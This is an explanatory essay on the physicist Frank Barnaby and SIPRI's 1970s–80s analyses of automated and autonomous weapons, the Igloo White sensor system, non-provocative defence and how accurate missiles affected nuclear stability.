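# Frank Barnaby's warnings about computerised and autonomous weapons

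## Who was Frank Barnaby, and what did his institute report about automated war in the 1970s?

Frank Barnaby (1927–2020) was a British nuclear physicist who spent most of his career writing about weapons and how to control them. From 1971 to 1981 he directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In those years the institute published an early and detailed account of the automated battlefield, meaning ground combat in which machines do some or all of the work of finding targets, deciding on action, firing and checking the result. Barnaby later titled a 1986 book of his *The Automated Battlefield*.

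Barnaby began his career at the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston, where Britain designed its nuclear weapons. He worked there from 1951 to 1957 and went to the British tests at Maralinga in South Australia as part of the job. He then taught at University College London and worked for the Medical Research Council. In the late 1960s he became executive secretary of the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. According to SIPRI's obituary, after leaving Stockholm he was a guest professor at the VU University in Amsterdam, took up a chair of international relations at the University of Minnesota in 1985, and from 1994 advised the Oxford Research Group, a British think tank, on nuclear issues.

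Sweden set up SIPRI in 1966 to mark 150 years of unbroken peace. The Swedish parliament pays for it, and its staff and board come from many countries. Its best-known product is a Yearbook on the world's arsenals and the attempts to limit them. According to the preface to SIPRI (1975), all the institute's publications draw only on open sources, a rule that mattered for a subject as secret as automated warfare. The chapter "The automated battlefield", in SIPRI (1974), rests largely on US congressional hearings and the defence trade press, so it is good on equipment that the Pentagon was willing to describe to senators. Barnaby supervised the whole Yearbook and wrote three of its chapters, but two members of his staff, John Stares and Carl Erik Tottie, wrote this one, and their judgements are not necessarily his.

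Automation means that a machine takes over a task a person used to do, as when radar aims an anti-aircraft gun. It is a matter of degree, since people may keep every other task. A remotely piloted vehicle, the 1970s name for an unmanned aircraft with a distant operator, may involve little automation, because the operator watches a television picture from the aircraft and flies it much as a pilot would. (For simplicity, Stares and Tottie also use the term for drones that follow a pre-programmed course.) An autonomous weapon is one that, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An army could therefore automate nearly everything and still have no autonomous weapons, provided a person chose each target.

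### One truck on the Ho Chi Minh trail

Stares and Tottie divide a battle into four phases: gathering intelligence, deciding, acting, and monitoring the impact. Soldiers and officers ordinarily do all of this with their own eyes and judgement, but machines would do it on a fully automated battlefield. No such battlefield existed in 1974. The closest had been Igloo White, the system the United States used to watch the Ho Chi Minh trail from 1967 to 1972. The trail was a web of jungle roads, mostly in Laos, that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South.

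Igloo White began because Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence, doubted by 1966 that bombing North Vietnam was slowing the traffic southwards. He asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, to study a barrier instead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the senior commanders in the Pacific all opposed the plan. The ground barrier across Vietnam failed, but the part in Laos, which relied on aircraft and sensors alone, survived. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, in *Igloo White*, puts the number of sensors dropped in Laos at more than 20,000, of which 80 per cent worked after landing.

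Suppose, then, that a truck sets off south after dark. Aircraft have already dropped sensors along its road in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string should survive. The commonest type, a seismic detector less than a metre long, has driven itself into the soil and left only an antenna showing, which looks like a weed. When the truck comes within about 300 metres, the vibration of the ground sets the detector off. A man on foot would have to come within about 30 metres. Other sensors respond to other traces of the same truck, and each has its own blind spot:

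| What the sensor detects | Range for people | Range for vehicles | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vibration | about 30 m | about 300 m | Can confuse a heavy vehicle far away with a light one nearby |
| Sound | about 30 m | about 300 m; up to 1,600 m for one model | Identification depends on the quality of the signal received |
| Metal | 3–4 m if armed | 20–25 m | Reacts to a spade as it does to a rifle |
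| Ignition sparks | none | up to 250 m | Misses diesel engines |
| Exhaust gases | none | typically up to 150 m | Fails upwind of the road |

No single sensor was enough, so the designers combined them. Usually, a seismic sensor stayed on all the time and switched on an acoustic one only when something moved, which saved battery power. A sensor's failure to react could also help identify a vehicle. If the seismic and acoustic sensors detected a truck but a diesel exhaust detector did not, the truck probably ran on petrol and was probably light.

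The sensor's radio carried only 500 to 1,000 metres along the ground, so an EC-121R, a converted airliner with a crew of 17 or 18, circled overhead and relayed the signals to Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand. The Air Force later replaced it with the QU-22B, a small single-engine aircraft that could fly with or without a pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that every operational flight had a pilot. Stares and Tottie write as though the pilotless version had seen service, an easy mistake to make when working from open sources.

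The second phase began when the signal reached Nakhon Phanom. Two IBM 360-65 computers (the Americans later withdrew one) held an electronic map of the trail and the position of every sensor, so the order and timing of signals along a string of sensors gave the truck's direction and speed. An assessment officer sat at a cathode ray tube. When he recognised the pattern of a vehicle, he called up a sketch of that stretch of road, and the computer moved the target along it as new signals came in. His assessment was the basis for an air strike. Stares and Tottie describe this procedure, in which a human still made the decision, as the most common one of the time, but they add that the technology did not require a human decision. A programmed computer could match a signal to a target and send the grid coordinates straight to an aircraft, a ship or a missile.

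If all went well, strike aircraft reached the spot within five minutes. In an F-4 Phantom, the on-board computer took the coordinates from the ground station, steered the aircraft to the point and released the bombs, so the crew did not need to see the truck. But nobody knew exactly where the truck was, and the Phantom's own position was uncertain too. Loran, which fixes an aircraft's position from radio beacons, was accurate to about half a nautical mile by day at best, and at night the error could exceed five nautical miles. Guided weapons, which correct their course in flight, are of little use when the target's position is that uncertain, so the Air Force turned to area weapons. One of the most common, the CBU-24 cluster bomb, scattered 600 bomblets over a strip about a kilometre long and 300 metres wide, and each bomblet threw out about 300 steel pellets, some 180,000 in all.

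The fourth phase used the same sensors. If they sent no signal after the strike, either the truck was gone or the sensors had been destroyed. Stares and Tottie thought that sensors often survived, and cite one that kept working after about 400 artillery rounds had landed on the small area around it. But the disputes over how many trucks the strikes destroyed suggest that this phase worked badly. The US Seventh Air Force, which controlled the strikes, reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that. Senate staff noted that the last total exceeded the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency settled on a formula that cut the pilots' claims by 75 per cent. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which gives this account, also cites the Air Force historian Eduard Mark,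 who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported, so they may have been less exaggerated than they looked.

Even if the claims are fully accurate, they do not show whether Igloo White worked, because the published figures do not separate the trucks that the sensors found from those that pilots found themselves. The AC-130 gunship, the most effective weapon against trucks, mostly located its targets with its own infrared and low-light cameras.

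### Water buffaloes, bulldozers and 600 tanks

The North Vietnamese adapted quickly. In 1968 a Pentagon representative admitted that the Americans usually captured a document explaining how to defeat their latest device within a few months. The North Vietnamese fooled the "People Sniffer", a chemical detector that reacted to traces of the human body, by hanging bags of urine in trees. Stares and Tottie repeat a report that water buffaloes carrying metal containers of petrol registered as tanks because the petrol sloshed like fuel inside a tank.

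A second failure was that the centre in Thailand received more data than it could handle. A computer could be programmed to discard insignificant data, but Stares and Tottie pointed out that it would have to do so without also discarding the unexpected, and an intelligent enemy will try to do the unexpected. This problem is harder to solve than a shortage of computing power, because someone has to decide what the computer should look for.

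The sensors also gave no warning of some 600 tanks that turned up in South Vietnam. Stares and Tottie suggest that bulldozers working along the trail may have saturated the seismic, acoustic and magnetic sensors and so covered the noise of the tanks. Another weakness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, was that many branches of the trail had no sensors, and North Vietnamese engineers were adding a mile or two of new road a day. Both accounts could be true, but if the tanks went undetected mainly because they used roads without sensors, better sensors would not have helped much.

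All this happened in conditions that favoured the system, since North Vietnam did almost no jamming and never seriously challenged American control of the air. Stares and Tottie conclude that automated techniques in South East Asia met with "only mixed success", taking into account that the Americans had rushed much of the equipment into use without proper testing. That conclusion seems to understate the problems they report with Igloo White.

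### Does automation make fire indiscriminate?

Stares and Tottie write that most of the criticism concerned the decision phase. Critics argued that sensors are poor at telling one thing from another and that transmitters and computers are imperfect too, so a person or machine relying on their output is likely to make serious mistakes about what to attack. The critics saw moving targets as the worst case. An attacker who has only a calculated position for the target will be tempted to use an area weapon to compensate for not knowing exactly where it is.

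Their own data on sensors support the first part of this. A seismic sensor cannot tell friendly troops from hostile ones, and a magnetic one cannot tell an armed soldier from a farmer with a tool. Brigadier General William Evans, an Air Force officer responsible for the use of sensors, supported the second part in February 1971, when he told reporters that the sensors could not locate each truck accurately and that the Air Force therefore covered the zone with "area-type ordnance".

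Stares and Tottie offer a partial reply. A signal that appears on a screen as the truck moves, they argue, may be a better basis for action than a late report from conventional reconnaissance, which may also have misidentified the target. This is a fair point, but a fresh signal improves the officer's knowledge of where something is much more than his knowledge of what it is, which was the critics' concern. The difference might not matter greatly on a road that only military trucks used, but the sensors could not establish that a given road was like that. Stares and Tottie concede that some launches may well have been indiscriminate.

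They are more worried when they return to the matter at the end of the chapter. They think automation may even improve discrimination where soldiers and devices work closely together, and an army has its own reasons not to waste ammunition. But they expect completely automated systems to appear in some areas and under some conditions, and they do not believe that better sensors and very sophisticated computers would remove the risk of indiscriminate fire. A device that identifies friendly troops by a radio code could help the troops who carry it, but nobody could issue one to a whole civilian population. In their most alarming example, set in peacetime, the computer in an automatic border defence releases a warhead by mistake, and it hits the territory or the guards of a neighbouring state. They ask governments to avoid such uses but propose no rule or treaty to prevent them.

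### Westmoreland's ten years

General William Westmoreland, then the Army's chief of staff and formerly the commander of American forces in Vietnam, made the boldest forecast. In an October 1969 speech to an Army association, reprinted as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he described combat areas under constant surveillance, where computers would help locate, track and target the enemy almost at once and the Army could destroy anything it found. He said that "no more than 10 years" should separate the United States from the automated battlefield, and he was confident that Americans would welcome whatever could replace "the man with the machine".

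Opponents of the war had attacked the idea before SIPRI examined it. The Harvard Crimson's *Teach-In Shows Role of Firms In Asia's Electronic Battlefield* (1971) reported on a teach-in where speakers argued that war by remote control dampens protest at home. Science for the People's *Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)* (1973) predicted wars so cheap, and with so few American deaths, that neither Congress nor the public could restrain the generals.

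Stares and Tottie do not address that political argument, and they partly disagree with it on cost. Science for the People estimated that a remote war would cost a hundredth of the air war then under way. Stares and Tottie expected highly technological warfare to strain even industrial economies and to leave poorer countries further behind. Some of their own figures do show savings, since they put a remotely piloted strike aircraft at about $300,000 and a modern manned fighter at more than $15 million. But the sensors, relays, computers and countermeasures around a cheap aircraft can still be expensive.

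They were sceptical of the forecast and did not expect computers to control vast areas and unleash enormous destruction without human involvement in the foreseeable future, at least not on the scale the speech seemed to promise. They expected an industrial opponent to jam the radio links that everything depended on and to contest the air, so nobody could count on dropping sensors behind its lines or keeping relay aircraft aloft. They thought full automation was feasible only in certain restricted areas of the world. Elsewhere, they expected armies to adopt selected techniques piece by piece. Ground sensors would serve defenders better than attackers, and an attacking army would carry its sensors in remotely piloted vehicles.

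They also doubted that Westmoreland meant what his critics took him to mean. They quote a later statement from Senate hearings in which he denied that "pushbutton" warfare was imminent and said the Army would still need tactical decisions that only human judgement could provide. The 1969 speech similarly describes a continuing need for skilled soldiers and mobile troops. So he was probably forecasting automatic detection and very fast fire with people still in command, which falls well short of an autonomous weapon. It remains unclear, though, how much judgement an officer can exercise when the fire is to follow "almost instantaneously".

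### Barnaby on the war of October 1973

Barnaby's own contribution on conventional weapons in that SIPRI Yearbook is a short chapter on the Middle East war of October 1973, in which Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The two sides committed about 5,000 tanks and 2,000 aircraft. Over three weeks, by his figures, they lost more than one aircraft an hour and more than one tank every 15 minutes. The number and variety of missiles struck him most.

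He explains why the missiles were so effective. Along the Suez Canal, Israeli pilots faced a belt of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles 20 miles deep, with different types covering high, medium and low altitudes. Each type used its own band of radio frequencies, so an aircraft had to jam a very wide range. Tanks had also become vulnerable. A soldier steered the Soviet "Snapper" missile with a joystick, through a wire that trailed behind it. With the American TOW, the soldier only had to keep a cross-wire on the tank while a computer worked out the steering commands. The Maverick had a television camera in its nose. The pilot picked out the target on a screen and locked the missile on to it, and the missile then guided itself. A person chose the target for all three missiles, but the amount of automated steering varied.

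Barnaby expected the war to speed up the development of several military technologies. Commanders would want better jamming equipment, weapons they could fire from a safer distance, and remotely piloted aircraft to get past the missile defences. They would also want more advanced sensors and computers to keep control of such a fast-moving battle. The success of guided weapons would therefore create demand for the automation that Stares and Tottie described elsewhere in the book.

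In 1974 Barnaby wrote that the "most disturbing lesson" was that a massive surprise attack with the most sophisticated weapons could in some circumstances bring an advantage. The Egyptian and Syrian missiles had sheltered large formations of advancing tanks, but Israel had shown that sustained air attack could eventually destroy such a screen. An attacker therefore had to take his objectives with massive ground forces before he lost his missile cover, because after that whoever controlled the air would have the advantage. In the 1980s Barnaby would take nearly the opposite view, arguing for defences built on the idea that missiles able to stop tanks and aircraft favour the defender.

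## What did "The Automated Battlefield" argue, and how was it received?

In 1982, the year after he left SIPRI, Barnaby wrote the chapter "Microelectronics in war" for Friedrichs and Schaff's *Microelectronics and Society*. The book was a report to the Club of Rome, an international group that had become famous ten years earlier for warning about the limits to economic growth. Its theme was that society would gain most from the microchip if it steered the technology towards its own needs. In other chapters, Ide, Curnow and colleagues covered the technology itself and its effects on firms, workers and the Third World.

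War was one of many uses for the microchip, a cheap, general-purpose technology. Igloo White was a special system that one rich country built for one network of jungle roads. But once factories make millions of chips for cash registers and cars, any army with an electronics industry behind it can put them in missiles. Cancelling a single military programme will not prevent this.

The US Army was already interested in AI and robotics. *R&D Plan for Army Applications of AI/Robotics* (Brown, Fowler and colleagues, May 1982) set out a research programme for one of the Army's engineering laboratories. A report written at the US Army War College, looking ahead to the turn of the century, predicted that programmable robots would help the Army in combat and save money and manpower. By 1984 the Pentagon was writing about "completely autonomous land, sea and air vehicles" that could scout and attack.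 Barnaby could therefore extrapolate from official plans when he wrote his book.

### Twenty or thirty years

Sidgwick & Jackson in London and the Free Press in New York published Barnaby's *The Automated Battlefield* in 1986, and Oxford University Press issued a paperback in 1987. According to a short 1986 review in Publishers Weekly, the American book trade magazine, Barnaby believed that warfare could become completely automated within 20 or 30 years (between 2006 and 2016), fought by machines and computerised missiles "with no direct human intervention". A bookseller's summary is less cautious, saying he foresaw that machines will fight all future conflicts. The review is probably closer to his view, since blurbs tend to drop qualifications.

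The publisher's description of the book lists the developments that were supposed to lead to an automated battlefield: better surveillance and target acquisition, more intelligent missiles, more destructive conventional warheads, and automated command, control and communications. The case rests on how these would work together. A missile that could search for its own target at the end of its flight would need only the kind of rough position that sensors had given over the Ho Chi Minh trail. An automated command system could pass it the coordinates without waiting for an officer at a screen.

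Warheads belong on the list because a more accurate weapon can use a smaller charge. The charge needed to produce a given peak blast pressure grows with the cube of the distance, so halving the distance cuts the charge to an eighth. A one-kiloton nuclear explosion 500 metres away and a kilogram of TNT five metres away produce about the same peak pressure (though the nuclear blast lasts longer and does more damage). A sufficiently accurate missile with a good conventional warhead could therefore take over some of the tasks that planners had given to small nuclear weapons.

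In the publisher's description of such a war, commanders watch mechanised drones on video screens and base their strategy on satellites, unmanned aircraft and underground sensors. The drones are remotely operated if commanders approve each attack, but autonomous if commanders only set the plan and watch. The phrase "no direct human intervention" suggests that they are autonomous, though the description fits either reading.

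Barnaby also seems to have thought that armies had strong motives to automate. According to the blurb of the Oxford paperback, weapons had become so lethal that people were less and less able, physically or psychologically, to face the battlefield. A reader who reviewed Barnaby's book on Goodreads in March 2025 says Barnaby also expected armies to turn to autonomous weapons as the supply of recruits shrank. This reader agreed with most of the book but complained that Barnaby kept declaring weapons obsolete, above all tanks and surface warships, and wrote that the tank had been "buried and revived more times than Dracula". One anonymous reader is weak evidence, but the complaint is reasonable, because a weapon that has become much more vulnerable can still be worth having if nothing else does its job.

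The forecast went well beyond the restricted areas in which Stares and Tottie had thought full automation feasible. Westmoreland had predicted an automated battlefield within ten years, but that period ended in 1979 without one. Chips had improved enormously since then, which is a good reason to expect better sensors and missiles but a weaker reason to expect war without people, because a more accurate missile or a bigger warhead does not help solve the older problem of deciding which data a computer should discard.

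### Killing "with nonchalance and without regret"

According to Publishers Weekly, Barnaby worried that such machines might fail to tell combatants from noncombatants. He also worried that, by allowing machines "to kill humans with nonchalance and without regret", the world might enter an age of "new barbarism". The review quotes these phrases but gives little of the reasoning behind them.

Barnaby had raised the same worry about noncombatants in the SIPRI chapter, but he now had Central Europe in mind as well as Laos. On a road in West Germany, an army lorry and a lorry full of refugees might produce much the same noise and ground vibration. Better sensors could, in principle, reduce this problem. If it were the only objection to automated killing, the right response would be to keep people in charge until the sensors were good enough.

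Barnaby's objection that machines kill without regret would still apply if better sensors kept them from ever hitting a civilian. He was probably concerned with the decision to kill, not just the weapon's lack of feeling, since armies had long used landmines and artillery shells, which feel nothing either. The person who lays a mine or orders a barrage can hesitate beforehand and feel remorse afterwards, but there may be no such person if a machine picks the victim.

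One could reply that human feeling can make war either more or less cruel. Soldiers have spared enemies out of pity, but they have also massacred prisoners and villagers out of fear, hatred or revenge, and machines lack those feelings too. Whether automation would make war crueller therefore depends partly on whether pity prevents more killing than hatred causes, which is a hard empirical question. Barnaby's phrase suggests a further concern that doesn't depend on the numbers. He thought the world might become barbarous, which seems to refer to the people who hand the killing over to machines. A society that did this might kill fewer people and still be worse because it no longer cared about the killing.

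### A defence unable to invade

The review calls Barnaby's remedy a "conventional non-provocative defensive deterrence". Non-provocative defence means forces that can defeat an invasion but cannot mount one. Barnaby had been working on the idea with the Dutch physicist Egbert Boeker since at least 1982, when the Bradford School of Peace Studies published their *Defence without Offence*. A longer version also appeared in Dutch.

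Barnaby and Boeker (1988) begin their argument in *Non-Nuclear, Non-Provocative Defence for Europe* with NATO's dependence on nuclear weapons. They quote General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who told the Dutch parliament in January 1983 that "we have built ourselves a short war". Rogers said NATO lacked the men, ammunition and spare equipment to fight for long, so it would have to escalate to nuclear weapons fairly quickly after a conventional attack. Barnaby and Boeker argue that many of these weapons would fall on West Germany and kill large numbers of the civilians NATO was supposed to protect. They conclude that the harm would be so great that the threat is not believable, which makes it a poor deterrent.

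Rogers agreed that NATO relied too much on nuclear weapons, but he wanted a different solution. In 1984 the alliance adopted his plan, Follow-on Forces Attack, to strike Warsaw Pact reinforcements far behind the front with conventional weapons. The plan depended on much the same technology that Barnaby was writing about. *Diminishing the Nuclear Threat*, a study by NATO supporters, likewise argued that new technology could replace the existing nuclear strategy, though it warned that the cost of conventional weapons was already "rising astronomically".

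The case against deep strikes is that they give even a government that wants peace a reason to attack first in a crisis. If each alliance can wreck the other's airfields and headquarters in the first hours of a war, the side that waits may lose the forces it was counting on. Waiting is much less risky if neither side has such weapons. Buzan (1987), in *Non-Provocative Defence*, identifies offensive weapons, and the fear of attack they create, as the problem that non-provocative defence is meant to solve. This differs from disarmament, which treats weapons themselves as the problem, and from traditional arms control, which was willing to let two offensive forces paralyse each other.

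Designs of this kind kept short-range anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, mines, and infantry who knew the ground. They gave up long-range bombers and missiles, and most or all of the large tank formations that an invader needs. Barnaby and Boeker's version gave up nuclear weapons too. The plan to give up tanks may be why their obsolescence mattered so much to Barnaby. If cheap missiles were about to make tanks and big warships useless, a government would lose little by giving them up. Giving up tanks would be a real loss, though, if the Goodreads reader is right that they were still useful.

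### The same sensors and missiles

Barnaby's remedy sits awkwardly with his warning. A defence that relies on missiles to stop tanks and aircraft must find them quickly and hit them accurately, so it needs much of the technology he warned about. Publishers Weekly reports both the warning and the remedy without remarking on this tension. Cremasco (1986), in *Implications of New Military Technologies and Doctrines*, observed that NATO had always tended to use technology to solve its defence problems, beginning with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. To some extent, Barnaby's remedy also relied on technology to solve a defence problem.

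Barnaby's remedy, non-provocative defence, is consistent with his fear of war between the superpowers. Whether a missile is provocative depends mainly on its range and the forces around it, and a short-range missile in a prepared position does not threaten another country's capital. Such a defence could also leave people to decide when to fire, since thousands of soldiers aiming TOW missiles would be formidable without autonomous weapons.

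But the definition of non-provocative defence does not require those soldiers. An automatic border defence, like the one that had alarmed Stares and Tottie, would be entirely defensive, yet it would kill with nonchalance and without regret, on the defender's own territory and among its own civilians. The remedy therefore addresses the danger that new weapons tempt governments to attack, but not the moral objection. Barnaby would have needed a separate rule about who or what may choose a target to address that as well.

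### Would it have worked?

Barnaby did give space to the military doubts. *Emerging Technologies and Military Doctrine* (Barnaby and ter Borg, 1986) collected papers from a workshop on the new weapons and what NATO should do with them. At the workshop, Charles Dick and Lutz Unterseher argued about whether a scheme from SAS, a West German study group, would be effective. The editors asked them to reconstruct the exchange and printed it as *Dialogue on the Military Effectiveness of Non-provocative Defence* (1986), but admitted that it was too short to do justice to either man's position.

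Any such defence risks being saturated, because an attacker chooses where to concentrate while the defender has to cover the whole border. Suppose a defender spreads 10,000 missiles evenly along 1,000 kilometres, and the attacker crosses on a front of 20 kilometres. If the missiles have a range of 5 kilometres, only the 300 or so along the nearest 30 kilometres of border can reach the attacker. With a range of 50 kilometres, about 1,200 can. But missiles with that range can also strike 50 kilometres across the border, so the defence begins to look provocative again. Advocates preferred to spread small units through a deep zone, so that the attacker's artillery had few targets worth hitting and his tanks met new missiles as they advanced. This helps, but it also means fighting across a wide stretch of one's own country. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, makes the same point about saturation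 of Europe's air defences today, and uses it to argue that Europe needs long-range strike missiles, a conclusion Barnaby resisted.

Countermeasures are another weakness, as the water buffaloes on the Ho Chi Minh trail had already shown. An industrial opponent would have much better ones. The European Policy Centre's *Europe may be closer to deterrence than it realises* reports that in Ukraine jamming cut the hit rate of some guided shells from 70 per cent to 6 per cent. A defender has some protection, because he can bury cables and prepare positions in peacetime, and wire-guided missiles do not depend on a jammable radio link. Still, a defence that depends on a few types of missile could fail quickly if the enemy learned to counter them.

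The hardest objection, to my mind the one that bears most directly on the definition, concerns lost ground.

An army that cannot invade may also be unable to drive out an invader who has taken a province and dug in, because counter-attack needs much the same tanks as attack. The SAS scheme tried to solve this by keeping some armoured units but making them depend on a fixed infantry network for supplies and information, so that they would be strong only inside the network. A nervous neighbour might still see those tanks as a threat.

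The underlying premise that missiles favour the defender still has support. An Australian Army paper suggests that long-range precision weapons and modern sensors may favour defenders, but predicts that the result would be static, exhausting wars of attrition. Such wars would be bad for the country where they were fought, even if the prospect of them deterred some invasions.

### Reviews and afterlife

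The enthusiastic reviewer for Publishers Weekly thought that Barnaby argued "persuasively" for non-provocative defence and described the superpowers as obsessed with offensive warfare. The reviewer praised Barnaby's remedy but only listed the problems of automated killing. The review, a notice of about a hundred words for booksellers and librarians, did not test the military case. The book also reached military professionals through Bottoms's *The Automated Battlefield* (1987), a review in the US Naval War College's journal.

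A decade before "The Automated Battlefield", Paul Dickson had already written a survey of sensors, guided weapons and pilotless drones for general readers. Kirkus Reviews found plenty in it "to make the hair stand on end". Barnaby added a detailed alternative defence policy.

That policy was briefly influential. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the United Nations that he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with river-crossing units, which an invader needs much more than a defender does. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, ending the threat of the invasion that the Western designs were meant to stop. Wiseman (2002), in *Concepts of Non-Provocative Defence*, traced the idea's rise and decline and concluded that it remained relevant. More recently, an LSE report on non-nuclear deterrence again argued for conventional defence in Europe, now combined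 with measures to make societies more resilient, and warned against a return to Cold War thinking about deterrence.

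## Why did Barnaby think computers and weapons research made nuclear war more likely?

Barnaby argued that weapons research was making nuclear war more likely long before he wrote about non-provocative defence. In his preface to the 1974 SIPRI Yearbook, he attacked the usual case for step-by-step arms control, which was that governments should first ban weapons that hardly matter, build trust, and reach real disarmament later. Barnaby replied that weapons technology would keep advancing in the meantime. He argued that new weapons bring "periods of considerable instability", each more intense than the last, and that sooner or later one may coincide with an international crisis and an irresponsible leader. He added that nuclear war "by accident or miscalculation" was always possible, and that advances in nuclear weapons made it even more dangerous.

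Barnaby's "sooner or later" requires the yearly risk of such a coincidence causing a war to stay level or grow, and he tries to explain in his later chapters why it would. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about a 40 per cent chance of war over 50 years. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, because governments learn from their scares, the total never reaches 20 per cent.

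### Weapons first, reasons afterwards

In a chapter on nuclear deterrence in the same 1974 volume, Barnaby claimed that governments first develop weapons and then devise strategies to justify them. American officials said in 1968 that they needed missiles with several independently aimed warheads to overcome Soviet defences, but government laboratories had already spent five years developing them. Officials also justified an American missile defence system by the threat from China in 1968 and by the need to protect missile silos in 1970, although work on it had begun in 1955.

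Barnaby suspected that organisations needed the weapons work. The Air Force division that developed land-based missiles would have nothing to do once it finished converting the Minuteman III, while its rivals had a new submarine and a new bomber to build. By 1979 he was describing a "military-industrial-bureaucratic-academic complex", because military budgets now also paid for so much university research (SIPRI, 1979).

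*Improved weapons raise risk of war*, an October 1976 newspaper article by Wilson, reported the institute's estimates that research and development took up to 15 per cent of the world's military spending and occupied about 400,000 scientists and engineers. Barnaby put world military spending at about $360 billion in 1977, so the research share would have been at most $54 billion. These figures show that the effort was enormous, but not that it drove policy. Barnaby's histories of particular weapons are better evidence for that.

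Barnaby thought arms control did little to slow this research. In 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed at Vladivostok to work towards a limit of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said this put a "cap" on the arms race. Barnaby objected in SIPRI's 1975 Yearbook that the agreement did not limit the warheads' accuracy, and that their number could rise until every missile carried as many as it could. In SIPRI (1978) he calculated that, under the treaty then expected, the American strategic arsenal would still grow from about 12,000 warheads to 14,600 by the mid-1980s.

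This part of the argument describes the 1970s fairly well, but Barnaby's conclusion is less convincing. He thought it would be simpler to abolish nuclear weapons, as part of comprehensive disarmament, than to make war of any kind acceptably improbable. Yet governments that could not agree to limit the accuracy of one type of missile were unlikely to agree to scrap all their nuclear weapons. And in 1987 the Americans and Soviets agreed to abolish their land-based intermediate-range missiles through the sort of partial negotiation he had thought a waste of time.

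### What accuracy does to a silo

The new weapons that worried Barnaby most were accurate ones. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used, and in the 1970s many of those forces sat in concrete silos. Only a very near miss would destroy one. In 1975 Barnaby took a measure of this from another of the institute's reports:

K = Y^(2/3) / C²

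Y is the explosive yield in megatons, and C is the radius, in nautical miles, of the circle around the target within which half the warheads fall. Doubling the yield raises K by about 60 per cent, but halving C quadruples it. Achieving the same increase with a bigger explosion would require eight times the yield. Guidance, and therefore computing, mattered more than bigger bombs for this reason.

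By Barnaby's figures, a warhead with a K of 40 had a 96 per cent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch. No American warhead had a K that high in 1975. In 1978 he wrote that the Mark-12A, which the United States was then deploying, had a yield of 370 kilotons and a miss distance of 200 metres, which gives a K of about 44.

He expected the advantage to shift back and forth between the two countries. Planned improvements would give the American missile force a total capacity to destroy silos five times greater than the most the Soviet Union could have by 1981–82. Warheads that steered themselves in the last part of their flight would multiply that capacity many times, and Soviet designers might not catch up until the early 1990s. The years in between were the periods of instability he had warned about in his preface.

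Cruise missiles were a weaker example of how computers made nuclear war more likely. Barnaby explained in 1978 that small computers and satellite maps had made them possible. A 37-kilogram guidance system compared the ground below with a stored map and could bring the missile to within a few tens of metres of its target. But a cruise missile of that generation flew more slowly than an airliner and took about four hours to travel 2,500 kilometres. Although it was hard to detect, it was too slow to be a good weapon for destroying missile silos before the other side could react.

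A larger difficulty is that a country with missile submarines keeps its deterrent even if it loses its silos. Barnaby acknowledged this in the 1975 chapter, where he wrote that Soviet submarines ensured that the United States could not disarm the Soviet Union, however accurate American warheads became. A year earlier he had summarised the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky's argument that a successful first strike against submarines, bombers and land-based missiles together was technically impossible for the foreseeable future. Barnaby also quoted a 1974 speech in which Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, pointed out that the first warheads to explode over a field of silos might destroy those arriving behind them.

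The institute argued that submarines were becoming vulnerable too. Wilson reported its claim that each superpower could continuously trail the other's missile submarines and was "certain" to be able to launch a successful damage-limiting attack on them. He added that many naval experts would dispute the word "certain". They had good reason to, because an attacker would have to find and sink nearly all the submarines at almost the same moment, and those that escaped could destroy dozens of cities.

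The argument has to rest on what leaders believe. In a SIPRI volume, Barnaby and his co-author Carl-Magnus Hyltenius worried that new weapons would encourage the idea that a nuclear war could be fought and won. It was "cold comfort" that events would prove the idea wrong. Barnaby's tables in the same volume help explain Soviet nervousness. About two thirds of the roughly 4,400 warheads on Soviet strategic missiles were on land-based missiles, which carried about nine tenths of the explosive power. The missiles on submarines would therefore have given little reassurance to a general responsible for the land-based ones.

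### Launch on warning

A government that fears losing its missiles in their silos may adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing them when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. Barnaby and Hyltenius wrote that accurate American warheads might push the Soviet Union into doing this, and they called such a system "provocative and dangerous".

Iklé had already described a vicious circle in which missiles must be ready for immediate launch because they are vulnerable, and this need for readiness makes them vulnerable. He concluded that governments should make their forces harder to destroy and aim accurate weapons at military targets. Barnaby agreed that relying on threats to kill millions of civilians was terrible, but he thought Iklé's remedy would make matters worse, because accurate weapons were the ones the other side would fear. Panofsky argued that there was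 no need to hurry a response, because enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate later.

Accurate weapons put pressure on the other side to respond, and launch on warning was only the cheapest and quickest option. Barnaby predicted in 1975 that the Soviet Union might instead put its missiles on mobile launchers, which an attacker could not target in advance. He disliked this prospect because satellites could not easily count mobile missiles, so future treaties would be harder to verify. But that is a much smaller danger than launch on warning.

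How much time would it leave? Barnaby quoted the physicist Herbert York, who said that the Soviet leadership could destroy America as a nation in less than half an hour. For shorter distances, the flight time of a ballistic missile on its most economical path is roughly √(2R/g), where R is the distance and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose that officers need five minutes to detect and confirm an attack, and that an order to launch takes five more to carry out:

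| Attacking missile | Distance | Flight time | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based, from another continent | about 10,000 km | about 30 min | about 20 min |
| Pershing II, from West Germany | 1,800 km | about 10 min | almost none |
| Submarine-launched, from near the coast | 1,500 km | about 9 min | none |

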